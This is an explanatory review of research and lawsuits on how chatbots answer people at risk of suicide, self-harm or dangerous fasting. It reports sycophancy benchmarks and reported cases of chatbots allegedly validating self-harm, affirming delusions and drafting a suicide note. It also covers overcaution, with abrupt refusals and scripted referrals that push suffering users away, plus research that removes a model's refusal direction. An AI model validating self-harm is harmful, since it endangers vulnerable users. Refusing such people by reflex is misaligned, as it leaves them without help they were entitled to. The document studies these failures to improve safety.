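The best-known measurements come from everyday advice and quarrels. Cheng, Yu and colleagues introduced the ELEPHANT test in *Social Sycophancy* (2025) and published an expanded version, *ELEPHANT* (2026). They start from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person tries to keep up in front of others. A model is socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much, for example by leaving a doubtful assumption unchallenged.

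In one example, a longboarder who had fallen badly and nearly been hit by a car asked how to become more fearless. A human adviser replied that the fear was healthy and worth listening to, while GPT-4o offered strategies for becoming more fearless.

In the expanded test, 11 models responded to 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered in earlier studies. GPT-4o then judged the models' replies and the human ones.

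| What the reply did | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the user's framing | 88% | 60% |
| Validated the user's feelings | 72% | 22% |
| Avoided direct guidance | 84% | 21% |

People questioned the framing in 40% of their replies, and the models did so in 12%. People also left the framing unquestioned in most replies, which is often normal because many questions contain nothing that needs to be challenged.

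Models also failed to challenge 86% of a set of statements chosen for their unsupported assumptions, such as a belief that one's partner doesn't care. Cheng and colleagues then gave the models both sides of 1,591 conflicts, using GPT-4o to write the side of the person at fault. On average, the models accepted both framings in 76% of the conflicts. A model that accepts both can't be applying a consistent moral view, because it accepts the framing of whoever is speaking.

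Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated part of the test on newer models. They used 1,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and sent each post through both the API and the consumer app.

| Model | Accepted the framing, programmers' interface | Accepted the framing, consumer app |
|---|---|---|
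| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 59% |

Most sycophancy research tests models through the developer interface (API), so it may understate how agreeable the ChatGPT and Claude apps are. Klem and Peters suspect that instructions to be warm and supportive make them more agreeable, but their study can't show which part of the product is responsible.

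The percentages are probably too high. Two people checked 100 of the replies and agreed with each other about the framing in 83. They thought 30% of those 83 accepted the user's framing, while GPT-4o, again the judge, classified 52% as accepting it. Cheng and colleagues had found much closer agreement in their own check, but their annotators had first discussed their disagreements in a pilot round. The gap between models and people in ELEPHANT is more trustworthy than the 88% figure because the same judge scored both, though that judge might score a model's polished paragraphs differently from a blunt human answer.

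The ELEPHANT figures show that models generally tend to accept what users assume, but can't be used to estimate how often a model would praise a dangerous fast. Someone who calls a fast an offering may not be inviting disagreement the way someone does when they ask Reddit whether they behaved badly. Companies also train their models specifically on self-harm.

### Whether training on approval explains it

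Developers usually train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. A program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies get high scores from the reward model.

This process can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. In the usual formula, the difference between two replies' scores depends on p, the share of people who choose reply A over reply B:

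score(A) − score(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If people choose the more agreeable reply 55% of the time, its advantage is about 0.2. In theory, training then multiplies the odds that the chatbot writes that reply by e^(0.2/β), where β controls how closely the chatbot must keep to its earlier behavior. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times, so a chatbot that used to write each reply half the time would write the agreeable one 88% of the time. Actual training only approximates this result, but the example shows how a chatbot can become much more agreeable than its raters wanted.

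Someone on a dangerous fast may prefer a reply that encourages it, while a stranger rating the same replies may well prefer one that objects. A company therefore takes a greater risk if it trains its model on users' ratings than on strangers' ratings. In both cases, people rate the reply before anyone knows how the advice affected the health of the person fasting.

Cheng and colleagues looked for this effect in public datasets of human preferences. In 1,445 advice queries, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The share that accepted the user's framing did not differ meaningfully, at 18% of preferred replies and 19% of rejected ones. A sample of 10,000 pairs from another dataset showed the same pattern, with 55% of both the preferred and the rejected replies accepting the framing.

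These data support the approval explanation for comforting language but not for accepting a user's framing. They don't rule it out for framing, because companies' rating data are private and most people who rate replies are not the ones in danger. A simpler cause may be that models learn to answer the question as asked. Someone who asks how to continue a cleansing has already assumed that it should continue, and a model that answers directly accepts that assumption without flattering the user.

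Attempts to correct the habit of accepting a user's framing also suggest that it differs from flattery. Cheng and colleagues retrained a small Llama model on pairs of replies in which the better one handled the framing as people had. This hardly reduced the habit, although the same method greatly reduced emotional validation. Oddly, training the model to be more direct made it accept fewer doubtful framings than training on framing did. Telling GPT-4o to challenge the user "when it is appropriate" made it challenge almost everyone on some sets of questions and almost nobody on another.

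### When a model agrees that self-harm helps

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a mild example of accepting the user's view while recognizing the danger. Mythos 5.1 sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping by acknowledging that it can relieve or regulate difficult emotions. It also sometimes validated a user's fear of seeking help, and slightly amplified the user's bad experiences with crisis services.

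Whenever this happened, the rest of the reply discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support. Anthropic still considers the statements undesirable. Before launch, it added an instruction to the Claude.ai system prompt that steers the model away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user says so. The instruction only partly solved the problem. The word "even" suggests that the model sometimes called self-harm effective when the user had not, which would mean it supplied the meaning itself.

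Anthropic's position conflicts somewhat with Edmondson and colleagues' suggestion that therapists accept that self-harm may serve a purpose for the person. A therapist who says this can spend the following weeks helping the person find another way to cope. Someone who reads the same sentence from a chatbot may close the app and remember only that part. Anthropic's caution therefore seems right for a chatbot, as long as the model doesn't deny that the person felt relief. It can acknowledge that person's experience without making a general claim that self-harm works, which others could repeat.

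Anthropic doesn't report how often these statements appeared. Its broader test used simulated users who talked to the model about suicide and self-harm over several turns. The model behaved appropriately throughout 60% of conversations without a system prompt and 94% of conversations on Claude.ai with a system prompt. The margins of error were 14 and 7 points respectively, so the improvement is real but its size is uncertain.

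This does not necessarily contradict Klem and Peters, who found that Claude accepted more framings in the app. They tested a different Claude model on quarrels, while the Claude.ai system prompt contains specific instructions about self-harm, so the app can be more agreeable about a dispute with a roommate and still be more careful about suicide.

Anthropic's reviewers also found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. Their example was a request to write in an extremist's voice, presented as a historical exercise. The published results don't show whether a sacred or artistic purpose has the same effect on requests about self-harm.

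### Deaths that led to lawsuits

Families and lawyers have published some of the most detailed accounts of chatbots that allegedly described a death as having a higher meaning. The lawsuits described here appear to be unresolved.

Austin Gordon died in October 2025, aged 40, and his mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI in January 2026. Cole (2026), in *Tell Everyone*, draws on her complaint, which documents years of his conversations with ChatGPT. Gray reportedly alleges that ChatGPT reworked a bedtime story into a farewell. ChatGPT accepted Gordon's framing of his death if he asked for the story, but supplied that framing if it suggested the story itself. A request from Gordon would match the creative-writing cases in Transluce's simulations.

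According to the complaint, Gordon told ChatGPT in February 2024 that he loved it, just to see how it would respond, and it replied that it appreciated him. By 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-4o, ChatGPT answered that it loved him too. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4o was overly sycophantic, though this isn't an admission of responsibility for Gordon's death. The new model may not fully explain the change, since ChatGPT also stored information about him and used it in later conversations.

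The family of Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old woman from Alabama who died in June 2025, sued in California a year later. Madison first used ChatGPT for emails and expenses, according to *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Her family alleges that GPT-4o later encouraged her suicide by stoking grandiose religious delusions. ChatGPT allegedly told her that she was a prophet and was not delusional. OpenAI did not reply to Harrison Dupré's request for comment.

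The claim that ChatGPT "stoked" Madison's beliefs leaves open who first expressed them. But if the denial is genuine, the possibility of delusion had already come up in the conversation. That makes it harder to argue that the model had no sign of trouble, and suggests that the model accepted or reinforced her beliefs.

The family of Jonathan Gavalas, who died in October 2025, alleges that the meaning given to his death came from Google's Gemini chatbot. His father, Joel, sued in federal court in California on 4 March 2026. Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*, citing court documents, reports that Gemini presented death as an arrival and gave it a technical-sounding name. Fortune (2026) reports that Gemini also drafted a suicide note that described the death as a way for Jonathan to join his "AI wife".

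Jonathan Gavalas told Gemini that he was terrified of dying, and it allegedly reassured him. If so, the danger was clear. His fear was also the kind of ambivalence that gives suicide prevention a chance, and the alleged reply worked against that ambivalence.

Joel Gavalas blames Gemini's design, and CBS News quotes his claim that Google built it to "never break character" and to treat distress as material for a story. A chatbot built this way could plausibly supply a meaning without any aim of causing harm, because a model continuing a story has to name whatever happens next. The complaint doesn't establish that Google intended this.

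Google expressed sympathy to the family, said it was reviewing the claims, and said it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports that Google also said Gemini had told Jonathan Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The complaint, as quoted in a second Fortune article, states that no self-harm detection was triggered and that there were no safeguards.

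These accounts overlap less than they seem to, because a model can write a hotline number in its reply without setting off a separate detection system, and it can do so one week and stop the next. Gavalas had used Gemini for about two months, and his father focuses on the last four days. The full conversations would show when the referrals came and what Gemini wrote alongside them. Google also pointed to an evaluation in which Gemini 3 passed every critical test, but it released that model after Gavalas had died. By April 2026 Google had not filed an answer in court, and the first case management conference was set for 2 June, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026).

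In October 2026, lawyers for the family of Mathias Habib, who was 15, made the clearest claim that a chatbot introduced the framing. Their press release alleges that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into philosophical conversations that presented death in favorable terms (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The release quotes the father and the lawyers but no exchange with ChatGPT, and includes no reply from OpenAI. The chat logs could confirm or refute the word "unprompted", though readers might disagree about whether a teenager's question about the meaning of life counts as a prompt. The lawyers expect the suit to join a group of coordinated cases against OpenAI in San Francisco.

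Other suits don't involve a higher meaning. In EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), lawyers for a 13-year-old allege that Gemini diagnosed her with several severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. A chatbot can also supply a meaning by describing a user as hopelessly ill, but that description doesn't valorize self-harm.

### What selected transcripts can establish

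If a quoted reply is genuine, it proves that the product could write it. Developers can then test for a failure they might not have imagined. A single reply can also show that a safeguard failed at least once.

A quotation is weaker evidence of who introduced the idea. Lawyers and companies both select what supports their case, as Google did when it mentioned the hotline. The user may have asked for a role-play forty messages earlier, or set up the phrase in another conversation. To assign a reply to one of the three failures, a reader needs the messages before it and anything the product had stored about the user.

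Transcripts also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Despair or delusion can lead a person both to seek approval from a chatbot and to die. Tech Justice Law says that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for Habib's death, but failing to find another cause doesn't show that ChatGPT was the cause. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people became less willing to take responsibility or apologize after a model validated their actions. That makes it more believable that a chatbot could influence someone in crisis, but deciding whether to apologize after a quarrel is very different from deciding to die.

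The lawsuits also don't show how common such replies are. Harrison Dupré counted more than two dozen suits over harm linked to ChatGPT by July 2026, and not all of them concern suicide. Families who never saw the conversations can't sue over them, and people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to. The number of suits is therefore compatible with very different rates. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that roughly 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT praised death to one in 10,000 of them, that would be 120 people a week, and at one in 100 it would be 12,000.

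OpenAI and Anthropic could produce a better estimate by scanning users' chats, as they did for Transluce, for replies that describe death, injury or starvation as good. Clinicians could then read a sample and record whether the user or the model said so first.

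## From recognizing danger to giving a good reply

A model can identify a fast as dangerous rather than cleansing and still answer badly. It may refuse to talk, give only a phone number, or give a careful warning but fail to take it into account ten messages later. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that some models could label a question as a sign of crisis but then answered it as a plain request for facts. More recent research has tried to find out what happens between recognizing the danger and replying.

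### What changes when a model knows about the danger

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models about 3,250 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Each model answered under four conditions: the post alone, the post with a note about its signs of risk, the post with a response protocol the researchers developed with clinicians, and the post with both.

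GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the replies. It counted a reply as a refusal if the model being tested declined to help, only referred the person elsewhere, or offered nothing specific to what they had written. Separately, it checked each reply for 29 faults, including inattention, stigma, wrong information, uncritical affirmation and overconfidence. The table shows what share of replies to Reddit posts had at least one fault.

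| Model | Post alone | With a note about the risk | With the clinicians' protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% | 57% | 3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49% | 59% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 72% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 64% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18% | 19% | 2% |

Knowing about the danger evidently doesn't ensure that a model replies well. The note cut Llama's refusals from 13% to 1%, but its replies contained faults more often. No model improved significantly on the Reddit posts after receiving the note, and four got worse. Results on the other two sets of posts were mixed, with some models improving a good deal.

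The protocol reduced faults significantly in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. That is impressive for a page of instructions, but the scoring probably overstates the improvement. Under the protocol, replies to people in crisis should be under about 150 words and contain no general advice. A short, scripted reply has few chances to contain any of the 29 faults, and the judge didn't score whether the person would find it helpful. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't show whether people would feel supported or seek help.

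### Why models refuse people who are suffering

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a crime. Goel and colleagues wanted to know whether the same mechanism makes models refuse people who disclose suicidal thoughts.

At each of its layers, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers ran ordinary harmful and harmless requests through six open models, leaving out anything about suicide or self-harm, and calculated a "refusal direction" for each layer:

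d = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests

Only Phi-4-mini and Llama refused the suicidal posts often enough for a full analysis. In both, the direction also predicted which posts the model would refuse outright. Given one refused post and one answered post, it ranked the refused one higher 73% to 90% of the time in Phi-4-mini and 88% to 93% in Llama, depending on the dataset.

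To test whether this was a cause and not just a correlation, the researchers removed the part of the activations that lies along the direction. If h stands for the activations and d is scaled to length 1, the new activations are:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

Llama refused 30% to 39% of the posts in sets chosen to include many refusals. With the direction removed, it refused fewer than 1%. Removing a random direction instead made little difference.

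The replies that replaced the refusals were often poor. On the Reddit posts, the share of Llama's replies with a fault rose from 48% to 72%, and the share that named suicide or self-harm fell from 74% to 53%. (Some of that fall may be less worrying than it looks, since a refusal often names the topic it is refusing to discuss.)

In another experiment, the researchers gave Phi-4-mini the protocol but restored the part of the activations that the protocol had suppressed. Refusals of the Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies had a fault, compared with 45% when the model had no protocol. The protocol therefore improved how the model replied, as well as making it less likely to refuse.

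None of this identifies a representation of suicide risk inside the models, and Goel and colleagues add that the models may not "think" a disclosure is a harmful request. They did trace the concepts behind 20 inattentive replies from three very small models. In one case, concepts about suicide risk activated concepts about crisis resources, but a separate template for a supportive letter shaped the reply. Twenty replies are too few to confirm this explanation, but it fits the behavior other researchers have seen.

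If words about suicide and suffering help trigger refusal, a model may refuse to answer a frightened person who states the danger plainly but talk with someone who calmly describes a fast as an offering. Talking would be better than refusing only if the model also objected to the fast. The study didn't separate posts that praised self-harm from other posts, so this is a guess.

### Noticing early and failing to act later

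Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the same gap over several messages. In part of its testing, a simulated user mentioned a source of distress, such as losing a job. Later messages didn't mention the distress, but answering them could still reveal information relevant to a suicide method. Sonnet 5 identified the risky context about as often as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but acted on it less consistently as the conversation went on and more often gave details it should have withheld.

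The card gives no rates for that part of the test. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 behaved appropriately in 63% of all the suicide and self-harm conversations and Sonnet 4.6 in 74%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. On Claude.ai, with the system prompt, Sonnet 5 behaved appropriately in 90% and Sonnet 4.6 in 82%.

Someone might mention feeling faint in their third message and ask for a fasting schedule in their twentieth. A model that expressed concern about the faintness but later wrote the schedule would pass a test of recognition, even though its warning would have made no difference to the person.

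Sonnet 5 did improve in other ways. It gave crisis resources sooner and was less likely to present itself as an alternative to a crisis line. But it also became more likely to introduce a diagnosis the user hadn't mentioned, usually depression, and the system prompt was less effective at preventing this. Someone who doesn't feel depressed and has just explained that their fast is an act of faith may stop reading at that point.

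A model can also recover from bad replies earlier in a conversation. In late 2025, Anthropic had newer Claude models continue real conversations about mental health struggles that older Claude models had sometimes handled poorly. This is difficult because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%.

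The models did much worse on the same test for sycophancy. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of conversations and Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5%. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 37%, because Anthropic had trained it to push back more, which sometimes felt excessive. The two tests aren't directly comparable, since the sycophancy test used a broad set of old conversations rather than selecting bad ones. Still, a chatbot that has admired a fast for twenty messages has to recover from sycophancy as well as respond to a danger.

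### From the model to a human being

Consumer chatbots have safeguards beyond the model itself. On Claude.ai, the system prompt, the classifier and the crisis banner can each make up for some failures of the model's training. Anthropic can change the system prompt quickly, without retraining the model. It gets the banner's contacts from ThroughLine, which maintains a verified network of helplines in more than 170 countries. The last safeguard is a person, such as a helpline worker, doctor, friend or relative.

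Only the last layer can examine a person who feels faint, and the user has to choose to use it. Someone proud of a fast has little reason to press a button meant for people in crisis, so the written reply has to give them one, which a banner with fixed wording can't do.

The classifier also may not reliably protect this group, because it is meant to detect suicide and self-harm, and a dangerous fast may not look like either. In their audit of Ash, Stamatis and colleagues found that a classifier missed many risky conversations that the conversational model had handled. The conversational model can also miss risks that the classifier catches, so it makes sense to keep both. But if a banner appears above a reply that encourages the fast, the person gets two contradictory messages and is more likely to believe the reply, because it was written for them.

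### What the published scores measure

Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 come closest to isolating one layer, the system prompt. The company turned off its production monitoring for these tests, so the classifier and the banner did not contribute to the difference between the columns.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | No system prompt | Claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide: appropriate throughout a conversation | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
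| Self-harm and suicide: harmless reply to one risky message | 99.3% | 100% |
| Self-harm and suicide: refusal of a harmless request | 0% | 0.45% |
| Disordered eating: harmless reply to one risky message | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| Disordered eating: refusal of a harmless request | 0% | 0% |

The system prompt raised the score for whole conversations by 34 points and led the model to refuse about one in 220 harmless requests about suicide and self-harm. It also raised the scores of the other three Claude models that Anthropic tested with and without it, by 21 to 42 points. These are large gains from written instructions, and they agree with what happened when Goel and colleagues supplied a protocol.

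The results in the first two rows don't necessarily conflict, because the tests measure different things. A reply can be harmless without being good, and a conversation fails if the model goes wrong at any point. Suppose each conversation has ten replies and the model handles each one appropriately 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would get through the whole conversation without a failure 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To reach 94%, it would have to handle 99.4% of replies appropriately.

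Without the system prompt, the model failed on about 4.3% of the risky single messages about disordered eating, roughly six times its failure rate on suicide and self-harm. Anthropic publishes no score for whole conversations about eating, but its experts read some and found that when a user described restricting food, the model still tended to calculate figures such as calorie estimates, mostly to persuade the person to eat more. A person who treats such figures as limits could use them to restrict further.

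The system prompt protects only people who use Claude.ai. A fasting or spiritual companion app that another company builds on Claude through its programming interface has neither Anthropic's system prompt nor its banner. Anthropic encourages developers to add similar protections, but users go without them if the developer doesn't. An earlier card, for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also reported that the models had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the Claude.ai prompt had largely fixed this. Changing the prompt is quick, but it leaves the weakness in the model that other developers use.

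Scores from different system cards can't be combined into a trend, because Anthropic revises its evaluations between releases. That is why Fable 5 scored 96% on Claude.ai in the Sonnet 5 card and 100% in the Fable 5.1 card. Fable 5.1 is no longer the company's newest model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade in November. The upgraded model has its own system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

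Comparing companies is harder still, because each writes its own tests. OpenAI tested the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on self-harm requests that included an image, and both scored 0.994 out of 1. That test was so easy for both models that it could hardly have shown an improvement. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI reported that the newer version scored 91%, up from 77% for the older one. In its response to the Gavalas lawsuit, Google cited an evaluation in which Gemini 3 passed every critical test, but that result is informative only if the tests were hard.

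None of these scores separates users who are ashamed of self-harm from users who praise it. A model that handled despair almost perfectly but responded badly to praise of self-harm could still score 94% if few of the simulated users expressed such praise.

### Asking about suicide

Clinicians generally recommend asking directly whether a person has thoughts of suicide. Many people hesitate to ask because they fear it will give the person the idea, and a developer might share that fear.

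The evidence suggests that asking people about suicide does not make them more suicidal. In a randomized trial published in 2005, Madelyn Gould and colleagues surveyed 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. Half the students were asked about suicide in a first survey, and two days later they were no more distressed or suicidal than the other half. Among students with symptoms of depression, those who had been asked seemed, if anything, slightly better off. A 2014 review by Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues covered 13 studies of adolescents and adults, and none found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people were asked about them.

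These studies mostly used questionnaires and interviews in settings where staff could help anyone who said yes. A chatbot asks without staff present, and it may be three in the morning, so developers need to prepare a useful reply for when the answer is yes. The lack of staff is a weak reason to avoid the question, because avoiding it doesn't help a person who already has a plan.

Models often don't ask whether the user is safe. Failing to establish this was the most frequent serious fault in Bentley and colleagues' simulations. Anthropic's reviewers found Claude Mythos 5.1 more likely than its predecessor to ask directly, and better at distinguishing suicidal thoughts from urges to self-injure. The distinction matters when a user speaks of sacrifice or purification, because the same words could come from someone who plans to die, someone who injures themselves to feel forgiven, or someone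 who is only giving up a favorite food.

When someone describes a dangerous fast, the model has to ask about physical symptoms as well as suicide. Someone who restricts food may truthfully say they aren't suicidal and still need a doctor that day.

### Respecting the belief and opposing the act

If a person calls a fast an offering, an AI can respect the wish to offer something without agreeing that starvation is a good way to do it. Edmondson and colleagues made a similar suggestion for therapy, which was to accept the goal and look for a less harmful way to reach it. When OpenAI revised the published rules for its models in October 2025, it similarly asked them to acknowledge feelings without reinforcing harmful or inaccurate ideas.

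When someone describes a dangerous fast as devotion, a single phrase in the reply can easily praise the fast by mistake. "Your discipline is admirable, but please be careful" does this, even though it adds a warning. "Your faith matters to you, and I don't want you to come to harm" is better because it acknowledges the person's faith without praising the fast, and it would still be true if they ate dinner.

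Therapists who work with religious patients go further and make the patient's faith part of the treatment. In spiritually integrated therapy, the therapist asks what the patient believes, treats those beliefs as a possible source of strength, and examines any that have become mixed up with the illness. For example, a patient who believes God wants her to starve might discuss whether she thinks God would want the same for her sister.

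The best-known trial for eating disorders, by Scott Richards and colleagues in 2006, compared three kinds of group session among 122 women. Women in the spirituality group ended treatment with fewer symptoms than women in the cognitive and emotional support groups. Because all the women were also receiving full inpatient care, the trial supports adding spiritual material to medical treatment, but it does not support a chatbot offering prayers instead.

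A religious tradition's own limits on self-denial can also help. Islam and Catholicism excuse ill people from fasting, and Jewish law requires a person whose life is in danger to eat even on Yom Kippur. Someone who would dismiss a doctor's objection as unbelief may listen to one from their own religion.

A chatbot has good reasons to cite religious limits on fasting sparingly. It may state the rule wrongly, or quote a rule from a branch of the religion that the user rejects. A very scrupulous person may decide that exemptions are for weaker believers. The user can also win a theological debate and then continue the fast with a new justification. It is better for the model to mention the limit in a sentence, suggest checking it with a priest, imam or rabbi, and make clear that the need for medical care doesn't depend on the answer. The ultra-Orthodox Jewish patients and the woman from the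 convent became ill inside devout communities, so a religious adviser's approval can't make a dangerous fast safe.

Art and honor need a different approach because they have no comparable set of rules. The model can discuss with an artist what the piece is meant to express and refuse to help with a version that injures anyone. It can ask a parent who believes their death would free the family whether the family has ever said so. This question addresses the mistaken belief behind the talk of duty, and the family may be able to answer it.

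### Bringing in someone else

Suicide prevention workers try to connect a person at risk with someone who can be there in person. Under Goel and colleagues' protocol, the model should encourage people in crisis to contact someone they trust, who could stay with them or take them to a hospital. The model must not claim that it has alerted anyone. A user who believed help was coming might stop looking for it.

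"Tell someone you trust" can be hard advice to follow. A person who feels like a burden will hear it as a suggestion to burden one more person. In a pro-ana community, the trusted person may be another member, and a victim of blackmail may trust nobody. A chatbot can also ask who would want to know, suggest choosing someone who isn't involved in the fasting, and offer to help write the first message, such as a two-line text to a sister. Chatbots are good at this kind of writing, and the person may find texting easier than calling.

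### Two replies to the same message

The adult in the earlier example has eaten nothing for longer than is safe, calls the fast a cleansing, takes the faintness as progress and wants support to continue. One poor reply would admire the person's strength and offer tips for the days ahead. A different kind of poor reply looks much safer:

> I'm sorry, but I can't discuss this. It sounds like you may have an eating disorder. If you are in crisis, you can contact a helpline.

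This reply doesn't encourage harm, so it would pass a test used only to check for dangerous content. But it doesn't mention the faintness, the most urgent fact in the message. It also offers a diagnosis based on little evidence and refers the person to a crisis service, although they have just said they are making progress. If they close the app, they will still have the same plan and another reason to think outsiders don't understand.

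A better reply might be:

> Becoming clean clearly matters to you, and I'd like to hear why. But feeling faint after this long without food is a medical warning, not progress, and I won't help you continue the fast. I'm asking you to see a doctor today. Starting to eat again can be dangerous without medical care, so it isn't something to manage alone. If you pass out, feel confused or have chest pain, you need an ambulance. Who could go with you? Have you had any thoughts of ending your life?

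The opening uses the person's own word, but applies it to a wish rather than to the fast. The reply then contradicts one belief, that faintness means success, and gives a physical reason to see a doctor that the person can accept without agreeing that they are ill in any other way. It refuses only to help the person continue the fast. The person's answer to either of the two questions at the end would determine what the model should do next.

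The reply leaves out the religious limits because the person hasn't named a religion. If they answer that they made a vow, the model can ask what their tradition teaches about vows that damage health. If they say they have nobody, it can help them think of someone. If they ask for a prayer a few messages later, it can write one for guidance or comfort, but not for the strength to go on without food. It should then ask again whether they have arranged to see a doctor.

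Clinicians might reasonably change this reply. Some would mention the ambulance first, and others would ask about suicide only after the person had answered once. Even the clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI often disagreed, so no wording will satisfy everyone. The better reply follows clinical advice, but nobody has tested either one on people who are fasting, so we don't know how many it would persuade to see a doctor.

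### What unnecessary alarms and scripts cost

Harmless fasts are so common that most alarms about fasting would be false. The over-refusal rates in the system cards are a poor measure of the harm from these false alarms, because they count only replies in which the model declined to engage. For example, a model that answered every question about Ramadan correctly but added a suicide hotline each time would have an over-refusal rate of zero.

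Goel and colleagues' results show how a model can over-correct. When they told Gemma 3 that posts from X described self-harm, inattentive replies fell from 12% to 6%, but replies with inaccurate information rose from 14% to 63%. The inaccurate information included irrelevant resources, resources that weren't credible, and unwarranted advice to escalate.

In research presented in 2026, Leah Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. Many had done so because they couldn't reach a professional or were afraid of burdening the people around them. A scripted reply telling them to contact a professional or a friend can hurt because it sends them back to options they had already ruled out. The researchers also interviewed 16 mental health experts, who regarded human connection as essential in a crisis. They concluded that a chatbot should prepare the person to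 contact someone, rather than only suggest it.

In 2024, Steven Siddals and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used generative AI for their mental health. Most spoke warmly of it, and some said it had helped them a great deal. But some had felt rejected when they received safety messages at vulnerable moments. Yang Ni and Tong Yang later proposed the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the damage that a sudden refusal may do to someone who has just confided in a chatbot.

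These studies relied on volunteers able and willing to describe their experience. People who called the helpline and felt better may have had less to say about the chatbot, and people who died are missing. The studies therefore can't be used to calculate how many lives a referral saves or how many conversations it ends. However, Sass and colleagues' review of professional support had similar findings: people who self-harm valued a good relationship and attention to their own situation.

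The two mistakes also do very unequal harm. A Muslim who sees an unneeded helpline number loses a few seconds and perhaps some goodwill. A person with a failing heartbeat who gets no warning may die. This justifies a low threshold for asking a question and including a number, but not for ending the conversation, because a refusal also affects people who really are in danger, and they lose the most from it. Goel and colleagues sensibly counted a referral as a refusal only if it replaced a real response.

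Referrals work better if they are accurate. Anthropic considers it an improvement that Mythos 5.1 no longer promised that calling a crisis line would never lead to contact with emergency services. Some people avoid helplines because they fear such contact, and a false promise might get them to call once but not again. The model can instead explain what usually happens and let the person ask the helpline about its policy.

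### How the published guidance differs

Anthropic's instructions are mostly about particular mistakes. They direct Claude not to suggest physical discomfort as a substitute for self-injury, because clinicians dispute whether this helps, and not to describe self-harm as effective. When a conversation shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should avoid precise figures for diet and nutrition and should refer people to a specialist helpline that is still operating. (An older and better-known American eating-disorder helpline has closed, and a model may remember its number from training.)

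In the protocol that Goel and colleagues used, the model silently places each post in one of three levels. The "crisis" level requires any one of suicidal thoughts, a wish to die, a plan, intent or a past attempt, or all three of feeling like a burden, feeling alone and having little fear of death or pain. The "elevated" level requires hopelessness or any two of those three. All other posts are "standard". For these, the model should give practical help and not raise suicide or crisis resources unless the post calls for it.

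Anthropic's guidance and the protocol also differ on details that matter to a frightened person. The protocol has the model call the US crisis line "confidential", although its own safety rules forbid the model to promise confidentiality. The protocol's crisis numbers work only in the United States and Canada, while Claude's banner adapts to the user's country.

The protocol, if applied literally, would mishandle the cleansing message. The person expresses no wish to die, no hopelessness and no loneliness. At most they show one sign, a reduced fear of harm, which alone would place the message at the standard level. The model would then offer practical help to continue the fast, as the person asked. If it chose the crisis level because of the faintness, the ban on giving information would prevent it from explaining why the faintness is dangerous or why eating again needs medical care.

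The protocol's clinicians had suicidal distress in mind, and this isn't a criticism of it for that purpose. A developer who also wanted to cover language that presents self-harm as admirable could add a separate check for physical danger that doesn't depend on the person's mood, and allow a short medical explanation at every level. The model would also need an instruction that when someone describes a serious risk with pride, it should ask about the risk before deciding that they are safe. The developer could test the change with little effort using Goel and colleagues' method, by running the old and new protocols on the same descriptions of dangerous and harmless fasts and having clinicians read the replies.
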